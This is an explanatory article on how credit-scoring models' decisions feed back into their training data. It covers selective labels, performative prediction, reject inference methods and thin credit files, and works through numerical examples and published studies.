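# Feedback loops in credit, fraud and regulatory models: how to find them and judge their effects on bias and trust

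## How a model's decisions come back to it as data

Banks, card issuers, benefit agencies and tax authorities use statistical models to decide whom to lend to, which payments to block and whom to inspect. Analysts fit these models to records of past cases. Once a model is in use, its decisions affect which new cases enter the records and sometimes how those cases turn out. A feedback loop occurs when a model's decisions change the data, people or behaviour that its later predictions depend on. Some feedback loops are harmless or improve the model, but others keep a mistake going for years while the usual accuracy reports look fine.

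Consumer lending shows the parts of such a system. An applicant fills in a form and the lender adds a credit report. The lender takes the model's features from these. Features are the recorded facts that the model uses as input, such as income, existing debts and missed payments. The model turns the features into a score, here an estimated probability of repayment. The lender sets a threshold and approves applicants who score above it. If the lender approves a loan, it learns the outcome a year or two later, which is whether the borrower has repaid. The recorded outcome is the label. The lender retrains the model from time to time, which means fitting it again on data gathered while it, or an earlier version, was in use.

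### Five routes back

In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) reviewed 24 research papers and classified the feedback loops they described by which part of the system the decision affects. They found five types, all of which occur in lending.

A sampling feedback loop occurs when a model's decisions change who applies. If a lender refuses most applicants from one neighbourhood, people there hear about it and fewer of them apply, so the lender's later data include fewer of them. In the extreme case, a group disappears from the applicant data altogether. This is hard to notice because the lender can't count errors for people who never apply.

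A model's decision can also change the person it is about (an individual feedback loop). A loan for a van may let a courier earn more, while a refusal may push him to a more expensive lender. Either way, the decision changes his ability to repay next year. The data about him may be accurate, but they describe circumstances that the earlier decision helped to create.

In a feature feedback loop, the model's decision changes only the person's record. A borrower's credit score rises if they repay and falls if they default, while a refused applicant has no chance to change their score in either way.

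A decision can also change the outcome the model is predicting. A lender that thinks an applicant is risky may approve the loan at a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Pagan and colleagues count this as an outcome feedback loop only if the lender uses the result again, for instance to retrain the model.

Finally, the decision can change the training data, which is called a machine learning (ML) model feedback loop. The lender sees repayment only on loans it granted. Researchers use the term "selective labels" for outcomes that exist only for the cases an earlier decision let through or singled out.

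The remedy for a feedback loop depends on the route it takes. Loops through applications or training data distort who is represented in the data. Loops through features or outcomes distort measurement, and loops through the person turn past treatment into real differences between people. If a lender's refusals have created a gap in real creditworthiness, reweighting the training sample so that every neighbourhood is properly represented does not address that gap. Several routes can also operate at once, and in lending they probably do.

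People may also deliberately change their behaviour to get a better decision from the model or to escape it. Pagan and colleagues treat this strategic adaptation as a special form of the loops through the person and the features. The model may give the same score to an applicant who pays down debt before applying and one who opens extra credit lines to improve his file, although only the first has become a safer borrower.

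There is only patchy evidence of how much this happens. Björkegren and colleagues (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, cite a study in which a census question about flat-screen televisions led people to under-report owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, so as to look poorer. They also ran a field experiment in Kenya with an app that imitated digital credit and rewarded participants if it guessed that they earned a high income. *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) summarises the results as showing that people who could see the rule's weights tended to shift their features in the right direction, though with a lot of scatter, while people with only a vague idea of the rule often moved the wrong way. Many mathematical models therefore describe real applicants poorly when they assume that applicants calculate perfectly.

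### Why undue pessimism lasts

Suppose a lender breaks even on a group when 85% of its borrowers repay. (If a default loses the whole sum, this means a margin of about 17.65 on each repaid loan of 100.) The model predicts that 80% of group B would repay, but the true rate is 90%. The lender refuses everyone in B, although each loan of 100 would have earned it about 5.90 on average. Because it makes no loans to B, it collects no repayment labels from B, so even retraining the model every month won't correct the error.

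With group C, the lender errs the other way. The model predicts that 95% of borrowers will repay, but only 80% do, so the lender makes the loans and loses about 5.90 on each. Because it lends, however, it can observe the outcomes. After 400 loans, about 320 borrowers have repaid where the model predicted 380, a gap far too large to be chance. Retraining lowers the estimate below 85%, and the lender stops lending to the group.

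The two errors cost the lender the same amount per applicant. But its undue optimism about C ends after a few hundred loans, while its undue pessimism about B continues for as long as people in B apply. Those people also suffer a loss that the lender's accounts don't include. Once lending to C stops, the estimate of 80% stops changing, so if C's members later become better borrowers, the lender will be too pessimistic about them, as it already is about B.

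*Neural Pseudo-Label Optimism for the Bank Loan Problem* (Pacchiano, Singh and colleagues, 2021) takes lending as the standard case of an algorithm that gets stuck because it receives no labels for the people it refuses. Its shortfall against the best possible rule therefore grows without limit.

Denrell (2024) proved in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that the asymmetry persists even when a bad first impression only reduces later trials instead of ending them. Psychologists call this the hot stove effect. In his illustration, payoffs average zero with a standard deviation of 1. A learner draws two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. If the first two average +1, the expected final average is 1/6, because the ten new draws dilute the lucky start. If they average −1, it is −2/3. Over all possible starts, the expected final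 average is −0.141, and about 59% of learners underestimate the true average. A lender that cuts back its lending to a group after one bad quarter faces the same bias. The bias fades as observations accumulate, so it affects small groups and new loan products most.

A lender can keep refusing a group even when it is right about the group's average repayment. *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending* (Bouyamourn and Tolbert, 2025) models a mainstream bank that overestimates how widely returns on minority borrowers vary, although their average return is the same as the majority's. A rule caps the bank's chance of a large loss, so it refuses the group indefinitely and never gets the data that would correct its estimate. A subprime lender serves the group at higher rates and sees how the loans perform, but the mainstream bank does not see those results. This is a proof about an idealised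 market with two banks. The paper starts from a measured pattern in the United States, where African-American and Hispanic borrowers, even those with good credit records, are more concentrated at high-cost lenders.

Real lenders usually see some outcomes for the groups their models disfavour. Some members of these groups are approved because their recorded features happen to make them look like good risks, and each one adds a label to the training data. Lenders can also buy outcomes from elsewhere. In late 2025, Upstart, an American online lending platform, matched past applicants to similar loans they had taken from other lenders and added these to its training data. According to Upstart's *Q4 and Full Year 2025 Earnings Call* (2026), that update and a companion one raised the model's accuracy advantage over a benchmark by about one percentage point on loans the company had made itself.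 The gain was more than 100 times as large on loans it had not won. The figure is the company's own, and it combines people whom Upstart refused with people who turned Upstart down, but it suggests how little a lender can learn about other borrowers from its own loans.

A few months earlier, Upstart's model temporarily tightened credit in response to economic warning signs. The share of applications that became loans fell from 23.9% to 20.6% in one quarter, according to American Banker's *Upstart stock drops as AI model 'overreacts' to macro signals* (2025). The chief executive conceded that the model had overreacted, and it then reverted. Economic signals return to normal whether or not Upstart lends, but Group B has no such signal to correct the model's pessimism.

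### Predictions that come true and predictions that defeat themselves

Refusing B does not make anyone in B default. The error survives because nothing tests it. A self-fulfilling prediction is something else: it leads to a decision which makes the predicted outcome more likely, as the higher interest rate does. (Pacchiano and colleagues call the stuck lender's model "self-fulfilling", which blurs the distinction.)

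A prediction can also prompt action that prevents the predicted outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and sends them follow-up care that keeps them at home. Similarly, a bank might phone borrowers at high predicted risk and agree lower instalments. If the calls work, the bank's records will show many "high-risk" borrowers who paid, making the model look inaccurate.

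Accuracy measured after deployment can therefore mislead. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical hospital that used to give palliative radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients. It now treats only those whom a model expects to live longest, who are the patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation. The patients who lose the treatment die sooner, which widens the survival gap between the two groups, so the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than it did before.

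They also proved a general result for a simple setting, with one yes-or-no feature and a past policy that treated everybody alike. If the treatment helps every group, and the new policy gives it only to people with a good predicted outcome, the model's AUC cannot fall after deployment. The AUC measures ranking accuracy as the probability that the model ranks a random person who has the outcome above a random person who does not. The result also applies to loan pricing. Suppose a lender used to offer everyone a low rate and now keeps it for applicants it considers safe. If a low rate helps everyone to repay, the other applicants now default more often than before, but a monitoring report would count the change as a success because the AUC holds steady or rises.

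### Persistence, growth, shrinkage and reversal

Bias here means a difference between groups in errors or treatment that their true outcomes do not explain. Group B faces such a bias, which persists but does not grow as long as the group's true repayment rate stays at 90% and the model's estimate stays at 80%.

A loop amplifies a bias only if it makes the bias grow over successive rounds of decisions. Suppose the refusals send B's members to more expensive lenders, their credit files worsen, and the next version of the model gives them a 75% chance of repaying, although 90% would still repay on this lender's terms. The loop has increased the error from 10 points to 15. To show amplification in a real system, an assessor needs the same measure of bias from several rounds and some idea of what would have happened without the loop. A large gap in a single snapshot isn't enough to establish that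 the loop made the bias grow.

Pagan and colleagues simulated all five routes on an online platform that recommends items to 1,000 users in two groups, and the effects differed. When users who received no recommendation left, one group shrank from 504 members to 89. When recommendations shaped users' interests, the gap between the groups widened. But when the loop ran through the recorded features, the platform's initial underestimate of one group's interest shrank from 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, to about zero, because each round brought in accurate new information. When the loop ran through the training data, the errors for one group vanished quickly and those for the other took far longer to fade. The simulations show only that each outcome is possible under the rules the researchers chose. In other settings, early chance can matter more than any initial bias, as when repeated inspections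 work like draws from an urn that gains a ball of the drawn colour each time.

A loan officer's bias against a group can even lead a model to favour that group. Suppose an officer is prejudiced against group B and holds its applicants to a higher standard. He approves only the strongest, judging them partly on interview impressions that he never records. Among approved loans, B's borrowers then repay unusually well for people with their recorded features, so a model trained on those loans will rate the next applicant from B too generously. Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that under these conditions, the more biased the human decision-maker is against a group, the more the model favours it.

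The result depends on the label used to train the model. If the lender trains the model to imitate the officer's approvals, or records every refused applicant as a defaulter, the model reproduces the officer's prejudice instead. The result also assumes that the officer had information missing from the data, and that the prejudice took the form of a stricter standard for approval. The theorem covers a single switch from human to model decisions, not the many rounds that follow. Even so, it is a reason not to assume that past prejudice against a group must make a model too harsh on that group.

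### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2021), in *Performative Prediction*, put many of these effects into one mathematical form. Performative prediction is prediction in a setting where deploying the model changes the distribution of the data it predicts. Write θ for the model's parameters, the numbers that fix how it turns features into scores. Ordinary machine learning assumes that features and outcomes come from one fixed distribution D. Perdomo and colleagues replace it with D(θ), the distribution that arises when the lender uses model θ. Let Z be one case, with its features and outcome, and let ℓ(Z; θ) be the loss, a penalty for the model's error on that case. The performative risk is then

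PR(θ) = E_{Z∼D(θ)} [ℓ(Z; θ)],

the average loss of the model on the data that its own use brings about. The parameter θ appears twice, so a change to the model also changes the population on which the lender has to judge it.

There are now two ways for a model to be good. A performatively optimal model, θ_PO, has the lowest performative risk of all. A performatively stable model, θ_PS, is the best model for the data that it has itself produced:

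θ_PS = arg min_θ E_{Z∼D(θ_PS)} [ℓ(Z; θ)].

Retraining a stable model on fresh data returns the same model. Another model might still do better, because its decisions would have produced different data.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between a stable and an optimal model with a biased coin, an example that can easily be applied to loans. Let X be +1 for applicants with a good file and −1 for those with a poor one. The model predicts repayment with probability ½ + θX. The true probability is ½ + μX + εθX, where μ is the real difference between the files and ε is the strength of the model's own influence, for example through the interest rate. With squared error as the loss, the stable value of θ is μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal value is μ/(1 − 2ε).

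When μ and ε are both 0.2, a model fitted before deployment has θ = 0.2 and predicts repayment rates of 70% and 30%. Once the lender acts on it, the rates become 74% and 26%. Retraining gives θ = 0.24, then 0.248, and settles at 0.25, where the predictions of 75% and 25% match the actual rates. The optimal model has θ of about 0.33. It predicts 83% and 17%, while the actual rates are 77% and 23%. Its average squared error is still lower than the retrained model's (0.183 against 0.188), because its more extreme predictions make outcomes more predictable. For applicants with poor files, this means more defaults. "Optimal" here refers only to prediction error, not to whether borrowers are better off.

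*Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019) considers a case where applicants game a model and its designer keeps updating the rule until it fits the behaviour it provokes. The designer would do better with a flatter rule, one that gives less weight to features applicants can manipulate, because applicants would then manipulate them less and the data would be more informative.

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have one clear minimum) and small changes in the model do not change the data too much. Without these conditions, retraining can alternate between models forever. In one of their examples, the outcome is always 0 when the prediction is at least ½ and always 1 when it is lower, so retraining alternates between predicting 1 and predicting 0. They also ran a simulation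 with real credit records, but used a formula for the applicants' reactions. Neither the proof nor the simulation measures how strongly real borrowers react to a real lender's model.

The convergence proof also assumes that the lender sees everyone's outcome. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, dropped that assumption and proved that retraining only on accepted applicants can produce a model as far from the right one as the range of possible models allows. In their example, every applicant would repay a loan. The feature value is −1 for nine applicants in ten and +1 for the rest, and the lender starts by accepting only those with +1. Because they all repay, each retraining pushes the feature's weight to its maximum, which gives applicants with −1 the lowest score the model can give. A model trained on everyone would have set the weight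 to zero and accepted all the applicants.

That example is not performative in the strict sense, because the model's decisions don't change whether people repay. The same is true of group B. Selective labels can ruin a model even when D(θ) stays fixed. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) observes that the concept of performativity is otherwise very broad; it includes election forecasts that change how people vote. An assessor who establishes that a system is performative therefore still has to find out how the model's decisions affect its data.

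### What an assessor asks first

The assessor should count the missing outcomes by group and by reason. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) analyses the records of a German bank that received 9,780 applications for consumer credit and accepted 4,000, of which 169 ended in default. The other 5,780 have no outcome. If the bank had accepted everyone, the default rate could have been anywhere from 1.7%, if none of those 5,780 had defaulted, to 61%, if all of them had. Creditors usually try to narrow this range with reject inference, methods that estimate how refused applicants would have repaid. *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* (2022) quotes a US banking regulator's acknowledgement that these methods rest on assumptions. The assessor should also ask whether another organisation, such as a credit bureau or a rival lender, holds the missing outcomes.

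Applicants can respond to a model by changing their behaviour, their paperwork or their decision to apply. Loan officers can override a score, and brokers can coach their clients. The effect depends on how much these people know about the rule and which features they can change without changing the risk. Repayment also changes for reasons unrelated to the model, such as a recession, and Fybish and Susnjak separate these external shifts from those the model causes. To tell them apart, the assessor can look for people whom the model's decisions did not affect, or compare the periods before and after a change of threshold.

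The assessor needs to know what the lender retrains, how often, and on what data. A lender that never retrains has no loop through its training data, though its decisions can still come back to the model through applicants' credit files. If it retrains monthly on loans that take two years to mature, its newest labels come from decisions by a much older version of the model. The assessor also needs to know whether the label is "repaid" or "approved", how the lender enters refused applicants in the training data, and where the test data come from. A lender that tests each new version only on loans it has granted will not find its error about group B in the test data either.

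## Estimating how refused loan applicants would have repaid

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan. The lender accepts 600, and 30 of those default, a rate of 5%. If it had accepted the other 400, 20% of them would have defaulted, adding 80 defaults. The true rate for all 1,000 is therefore 11%. But the lender's records contain only 30 defaults and 570 repaid loans, with no outcome for the 400 it refused. If none of the refused applicants would have defaulted, the overall rate is 3%, and if all of them would have, it is 43%. The lender cannot tell from its records where in that range the true rate lies.

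Collecting more data under the same policy wouldn't narrow the range. After a million applications the lender would know the 5% very precisely, but the range for all applicants would still be 3% to 43%. The lender needs either outcomes from another source or an assumption about how refused applicants differ from accepted ones. Methods of reject inference differ mainly in the assumption they make.

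### Filling in the 400 missing outcomes

To see how the methods work, suppose the lender records one feature, whether an applicant's credit file is good or poor.

| Credit file | Accepted | Of these, defaulted | Refused | Of these, would have defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 500 | 20 (4%) | 100 | 8 (8%) |
| Poor | 100 | 10 (10%) | 300 | 72 (24%) |

The lender knows everything in the table except the last column. In both rows the refused applicants are riskier than the accepted ones, because the loan officers also looked at bank statements and did not record what they found.

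Reweighting uses the accepted borrowers to represent everyone who applied. The lender accepted 500 of the 600 applicants with good files, so each of those 500 counts 1.2 times. It accepted 100 of the 400 with poor files, so each of those 100 counts four times. The weighted number of defaults is 20 × 1.2 + 10 × 4 = 64, or 6.4% of the 1,000 applicants. That is closer to the true rate of 11% than the 5% seen among accepted borrowers, but still far below it.

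The method assumes that applicants with the same recorded features would repay equally often whether the lender accepted or refused them. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is reasonable if the lender decides by score alone and keeps a record of every feature used in the score. It fails when staff overrule the score for reasons not recorded in the data. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of staff who refuse an applicant with a good score because of a county court judgment.

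Reweighting also fails when the lender has accepted too few people of some kind. The German bank with 9,780 applications accepted 63.4% of its existing customers but only 6.5% of new ones. When *The price of a weak shadow variable* reweighted the bank's accepted loans, one loan counted 307 times. The weighted sample held about as much information as 342 equally weighted applications. If the bank had accepted no new customers, there would have been no loans from that group to reweight.

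The lender can also assign outcomes by score. It fits a model to the accepted loans, scores the refused applicants with it and marks everyone above some predicted risk as a defaulter. In the example, the model predicts a default risk of 4% for good files and 10% for poor ones. With a cutoff of 8%, the lender marks all 300 refused applicants with poor files as defaulters, and the estimated overall default rate is 33%. With a cutoff of 12%, it marks nobody, and the rate is 3%. The crudest version marks every refused applicant as a defaulter, which assumes that every refusal was correct.

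Parcelling, a milder version, assigns defaults to refused applicants in proportion to an assumed risk in each score band. If the lender assumes that refused applicants are twice as risky as accepted ones in the same band, the estimated overall default rate is 9.8%. If it assumes they are three times as risky, the estimate is 13.2%. The true multiples are 2 for good files and 2.4 for poor ones, so an analyst who guessed a multiple near these would get close to the true rate. But the analyst could not tell from the lender's own records which guess was good.

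Selection models are designed to estimate that difference. *Reject Inference, Augmentation, and Sample Selection* (Banasik and Crook, 2005) traces them to the concern that a missing variable affects both acceptance and repayment, as the bank statements do here. The best-known model, by the economist James Heckman, first uses all 1,000 applications to estimate each person's chance of acceptance. It then fits the default model to the accepted loans, with an extra term that is larger the less likely acceptance was. Someone accepted despite a low estimated chance probably had something unrecorded in their favour. If such borrowers repay better than their files suggest, the model predicts that refused applicants with the same files would have repaid worse.

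A Heckman model works only if the unrecorded influences on acceptance and repayment follow a particular joint distribution, usually the normal. Data on something that affects acceptance but not repayment, such as a branch's lending quota that month, also help greatly. Without them, the correction depends almost entirely on the assumed distribution. Kozodoi and colleagues found in simulations that a Heckman model does badly when the existing score decides nearly every application. It beat their own method only when staff had overruled the score in more than 20% of applications.

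In self-labelling, the lender's model labels the refused applicants it is most confident about. The lender then adds them to the training data, refits the model and repeats the process, which creates a feedback loop even if the lender makes no new loans. The method assumes that the model's confident predictions are right even for people unlike those it has learned from. In the example, the model would be most confident about the 100 refused applicants with good files and would label them all "repaid", although 8 would have defaulted. The next version would then learn from 600 good files with 20 defaults, and its estimated default rate for such files would fall from 4% to 3.3%, when the true rate is 4.7%.

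Newer versions limit the damage by labelling fewer people. Kozodoi and colleagues first drop the refused applicants who look least like accepted ones, because their labels would be guesswork, and those who look most like accepted ones, because they add little information. A simple model then labels some of the rest, more of them as defaults than as repayments, and a more flexible model learns from the result. Ribeiro and Raimundo (2025), in *Balancing Performance and Reject Inclusion*, label only the refused applicants most similar to accepted ones. If a lender has always refused a group, its members may differ too much from accepted applicants to receive any labels, so the method would not correct the model's errors about them.

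Finally, the lender can check how refused applicants repaid loans from other lenders, as Upstart did. Suppose a credit bureau shows that 240 of the 400 refused applicants took a similar loan elsewhere and 36 of them defaulted. The possible default rate for all 1,000 applicants then narrows from 3–43% to 6.6–22.6%. This assumes that the 240 would have repaid this lender as they repaid the other one, but a higher interest rate elsewhere may have caused some of the defaults.

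The 160 people with no other loan are still missing from the data, and they may be worse risks. If the lender assumes they default at the same 15% rate as the 240, it estimates 60 defaults among the refused instead of 80. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) points out that some lenders cannot buy such data.

### Why a bank's own records may not be enough

A sophisticated correction can achieve little, as the German bank's data show. In 2013 Michael Bücker and colleagues analysed them with a selection model that allowed acceptance to depend on the applicant's true risk as well as on recorded features. The model needed a shadow variable, as statisticians now call a feature that helps to predict repayment but has no influence of its own on acceptance. They chose the number of months an applicant had lived at the current address, because it was the feature least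 related to the bank's decisions.

In *The price of a weak shadow variable*, Bücker reproduced the earlier analysis almost to the last decimal place. He then tested whether months at the address predicted default. It scored 0.33, against a usual minimum of 10. Of the bank's 13 features, only the credit bureau score passed that minimum, but it was also among the strongest influences on acceptance.

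The published model estimated that, among applicants with the same file, the odds of acceptance were about 939 times higher for a good risk than for a bad one. Bücker's recalculated 95% range runs from 1.6 to about 630,000. He does not guarantee that its coverage is exactly 95%, but this hardly matters because the range is wide enough to include both a bank that could barely tell good risks from bad and one that almost never confused them.

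The same check on 1.8 million applications to Lending Club, an American online lender, found no usable shadow variable either. This happens because lenders that want to avoid defaults use whatever predicts them, so a feature that predicts repayment well usually influences acceptance too. A shadow variable is therefore hardest to find where lenders choose their borrowers most carefully.

Bücker also tried a weaker assumption on the bank's existing customers, that among people with the same recorded features, a good risk was at most 1.65 times as likely to be accepted as a bad one. When he fitted the scorecard to accepted loans, nine of its coefficients had looked statistically significant. Under the weaker assumption, only one of those nine, the coefficient for the lowest class of credit bureau score, kept the same sign throughout its 95% range.

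### Tests on applicants whose outcomes are known

Doubts about reject inference go back at least to Hand and Henley in 1993. In 2004, Crook and Banasik found that the more applicants a lender accepted, the less it gained from reweighting. According to *Reject Inference* (2025), some researchers still attribute any benefit of reject inference to chance, while others consider it good practice that can bring moderate improvements.

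The dispute has lasted so long partly because most researchers tested their methods on accepted loans, which cannot show whether a method works for refused applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues had better data from Monedo, an online lender that gave them 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain. Monedo had accepted 39,579 and refused 18,047, and had approved the other 1,967 at random, including people it would normally refuse. Borrowers fell behind for at least three months in a row on 39% of the ordinary accepted loans and 66% of the randomly approved ones.

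They trained a model with each method and tested it on the random sample. The table gives each model's AUC (its ranking accuracy) and the share of bad loans if the lender accepts only the best-scored 20% to 40% of applicants.

| Treatment of refused applicants | AUC | Bad loans among those accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| Mark all as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Label by credit bureau score | 0.798 | 25.1% |
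| Label by a score cutoff | 0.803 | 24.6% |
| Parcelling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model, two-step version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Filtered self-labelling | 0.817 | 22.1% |

Most of the methods barely differ from doing nothing, and marking every refused applicant as a defaulter gives much worse results. Kozodoi and colleagues' own method performs best, but it avoids fewer than two bad loans in every hundred. The test covers one lender with unusually high default rates. The bureau method in the table used only the applicants' bureau scores, so it does not test the use of real outcomes from other lenders.

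The researchers gained much more by changing how they tested the model. When they tested it only on accepted loans, their estimate of its AUC was typically wrong by about 0.12, far more than the differences between most methods. Including refused applicants in the test cut the error to about 0.01. They drew a random outcome for each refused applicant, using an earlier model's probability of default, and then calculated the AUC. They repeated this many times and averaged the results. They estimated that a lender using this procedure to decide how many applicants to accept would raise its profit by about 8%, although they had to assume the loan amounts and interest rates.

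The procedure still depends on the earlier model. In simulations it worked better than testing on accepted loans, even when that model was poor. But if the earlier model overestimated the default risk of group B from the previous section, the drawn outcomes will contain too many defaults for that group, and the test will make the overestimate look correct.

At Monedo, refused applicants were riskier, and the mistake was mostly to underestimate that risk, as models trained only on accepted loans tend to do. Reject inference may then make the next model stricter, so using it to improve prediction does not in itself help refused applicants.

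### Retraining round after round

Whether errors build up under retraining depends on the data each round adds. Kozodoi and colleagues simulated a lender that retrained its model over 500 batches of applications, using only the loans it had accepted. The model slowly improved, because each batch added to the data already collected. But it never performed as well as a model trained on every outcome, and the loans it accepted went bad about six percentage points more often on average. The lender would not have known this, because a test on past accepted loans put the bad rate at 1.4%, while the rate on new applicants was 21%.

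The outcome can be much worse. As Valdrighi and colleagues proved, retraining on accepted applicants can ruin a model even when nobody changes their behaviour. The proof rests on one artificial population, so it doesn't tell an assessor how common the problem is. They also offer a partial remedy, which requires an upper and a lower limit on each refused applicant's probability of repayment. The lender uses the real outcomes for accepted loans and a near-worst-case penalty within those limits for the others. For a standard scoring model, one round of this differs from a round with every outcome known by at most

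(R/γ) · E[(1 − O)(u − l)].

Here O is 1 for an accepted applicant and 0 for a refused one, and u and l are the upper and lower limits. R is the maximum size of the features, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves around its minimum. With 400 of 1,000 applicants refused and no information about them, the expectation is 0.4 × 1 = 0.4. If outside data place each refused applicant's probability within a band 0.2 wide, the expectation falls to 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. In simulated lending, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome. But the guarantee holds only if the limits contain the true probabilities, and they may not if the lender takes the limits from its own mistaken model.

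In *The Illusion of Improvement* (2026), Scarone and Baeza-Yates examined what happens when a lender uses reject inference in a retraining cycle. According to *The price of a weak shadow variable*, they found that accuracy (the share of all predictions that are right) can rise while recall (the share of actual defaulters whom the model identifies) collapses.

In the example of 1,000 applicants, accuracy can rise while recall falls. If one version of the model flags 200 people and catches 60 of the 110 defaulters, it is right about 810 applicants, so its accuracy is 81% and its recall is 55%. If a later version flags only 20 people, 12 of them defaulters, it is right about 894 applicants, so its accuracy is 89% but its recall is 11%. Because most people repay, a model can gain accuracy by flagging fewer applicants. If the lender tests the model on labels it inferred itself, the model can also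 score well by matching the lender's earlier guesses.

### Thin credit files

Besides not knowing how refused applicants would have repaid, lenders have little data on applicants who have had few loans or have only a short credit history. Lenders call these records thin files. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, studied the effect of thin files on American mortgage applicants, using credit bureau records from 2009 to 2017. To estimate how refused applicants would have repaid, they checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan within two years. More than 90% of applicants had another loan or card on file.

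VantageScore 3.0, a widely used credit score, had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for people with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as non-minority applicants to have only one or two accounts. Overall, the AUC was 0.81 for minority applicants and 0.86 for non-minority applicants. It was 0.79 for the quarter of applicants with the lowest incomes and 0.87 for the rest.

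Blattner and Nelson trained their own models on up to 219 features, fitted separate models to each group and gave the groups equal weight, but the gap between groups hardly changed. Thin credit files, past defaults and little variety in loan types explained about half of it. The researchers found signs that the rest comes from less predictable lives, such as incomes that swing more with the economy.

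A noisy score harms good applicants from a group with a low average. A careful lender combines what it learns about a person with what it knows about the group. In a simplified version of Blattner and Nelson's model, with a single score, its estimate is

x = (h·s + h₀·μ) / (h + h₀),

where s is what the score indicates about the applicant and μ is the group's average. The weight h is the precision of the score, and h₀ is larger the more alike the group's members are. Suppose the group's average chance of repayment is 80%, an applicant's own record points to 92%, and the lender requires 85%. If the record gets three-quarters of the weight, the estimate is 89% and the lender approves the loan. If the record is thin and gets only 40%, the estimate is 84.8% and the lender refuses. It has made no mistake about the group's average, and it has no prejudice against the applicant.

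Blattner and Nelson estimated that the noise in the score, measured by its standard deviation, was 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others. They calculated that if the scores were equally precise for both groups, the minority approval rate would rise by 8 percentage points, about half the gap between the groups. Nearly half of that rise would come from applicants whose true risk was low enough for approval. For low-income applicants the rise would be only 0.8 percentage points, partly because more precise scores would also lead lenders to reject some applicants they now approve by mistake.

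These results come from an economic model fitted to real data, and nobody has tested them by making the scores equally precise and observing how lenders respond. The model assumes normally distributed risks and competitive lenders, and its estimates for low-income applicants rest on weaker evidence than those for minority applicants. The researchers did not measure a feedback loop, but they suggest that the problem may perpetuate itself because people who cannot get credit cannot build the record that would make their scores more precise.

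### What to ask the lender to show

An assessor who counts missing outcomes by group should separate new customers from existing ones, because the lender may have accepted very few new ones. A lender that reweights its data should also report the largest weight and the effective sample size, because a single loan that counts 307 times is a warning sign regardless of the overall result.

The lender should then explain how it made its past decisions by providing the earlier versions of the score, the features they used and the number of times staff overruled them. It can defend the assumption behind reweighting if it has always followed a documented score, but not if staff often overruled the score for unrecorded reasons. In that case, it may also no longer have the features it would need to correct the problem.

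If the training data contain inferred outcomes, the assessor needs to know how many there are, which method produced them and who chose its settings. The lender should repeat the analysis with other plausible settings and report which applicants' decisions change. One way to do this, described in *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026), is to set a limit on how far the odds of default may differ between accepted and refused people with the same features. In the example, a limit of 2 gives an overall default rate between 4.8% and 9.2%, which excludes the true rate of 11%. A limit of 3 widens the range to between 4.2% and 11.6%, which includes it. The lender cannot tell from its records which limit is right, so it has to defend its choice with other evidence.

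The most useful evidence is a test on real outcomes for people the lender would normally refuse. These outcomes may come from a credit bureau, another lender or a small share of applicants accepted at random. The lender does not need to trace everyone. In experiments where Mansouri hid known loan repayments, recovering the most informative 16% or so of the missing outcomes removed a median 61% of the uncertainty about large prediction errors, while recovering the same share at random removed 16%.

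The assessor should see recall as well as accuracy for each version of the model since the first, measured on those real outcomes and broken down by group and by number of accounts on file. If the model is poor at ranking people with few accounts, the lender should show what other information it checks before refusing them, such as rent payments or bank transactions, and whether that information improves its predictions for them.

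## Measuring how lending changes borrowers and who applies next

A lender's decision can change an applicant's risk, through the price of the loan and the borrower's credit record, and it can change who applies next. Reject inference doesn't account for these effects because it treats risk as a fixed fact that the lender failed to observe. An assessor needs to know how large the effects are, because a weak one may fade by itself while a strong one can make a false prediction persist for years.

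### Price and default

Borrowers who pay high rates default more often, but lenders charge high rates to people they already consider risky. An expensive loan may also mainly attract people who have no better offer. To isolate the effect of the rate, a lender has to vary it at random among people who already have the loan.

A large Mexican bank did this with a credit card meant for people with little or no credit history. Castellanos, Jiménez-Hernández and colleagues (2025) analysed the results in *Contract Terms, Employment Shocks, and Default in Credit Cards*. From March 2007 to May 2009, the bank randomly assigned 144,000 existing cardholders annual interest rates of 15%, 25%, 35% or 45%, and set their minimum monthly payments at either 5% or 10% of the debt. The cardholders did not know they were in an experiment, and the bank hid the assignments from the department that set credit limits.

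Among borrowers who paid 45% interest and had the lower minimum payment, 19% defaulted within 26 months. Cutting the rate to 15% reduced default by 2.5 percentage points. The higher rate therefore caused some defaults, but far fewer than regulators at Mexico's central bank expected. They had predicted a fall of 8.6 points after 18 months, but the actual fall by then was about 1 point.

Job loss raised default by 7.6 points over 18 months, about seven times the effect of the 30-point difference in interest. To measure this, the researchers matched the cardholders to social security records and looked at people who lost their jobs when their employers cut staff, since such losses have little to do with the worker's own conduct. The two effects were similar per peso, with each 1,000 pesos of lost cash over 18 months associated with roughly 0.4 to 0.5 points more default. High interest rates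 therefore seem to raise default by leaving borrowers with less cash. The rate cut helped most where cardholders had already used most of their credit limit.

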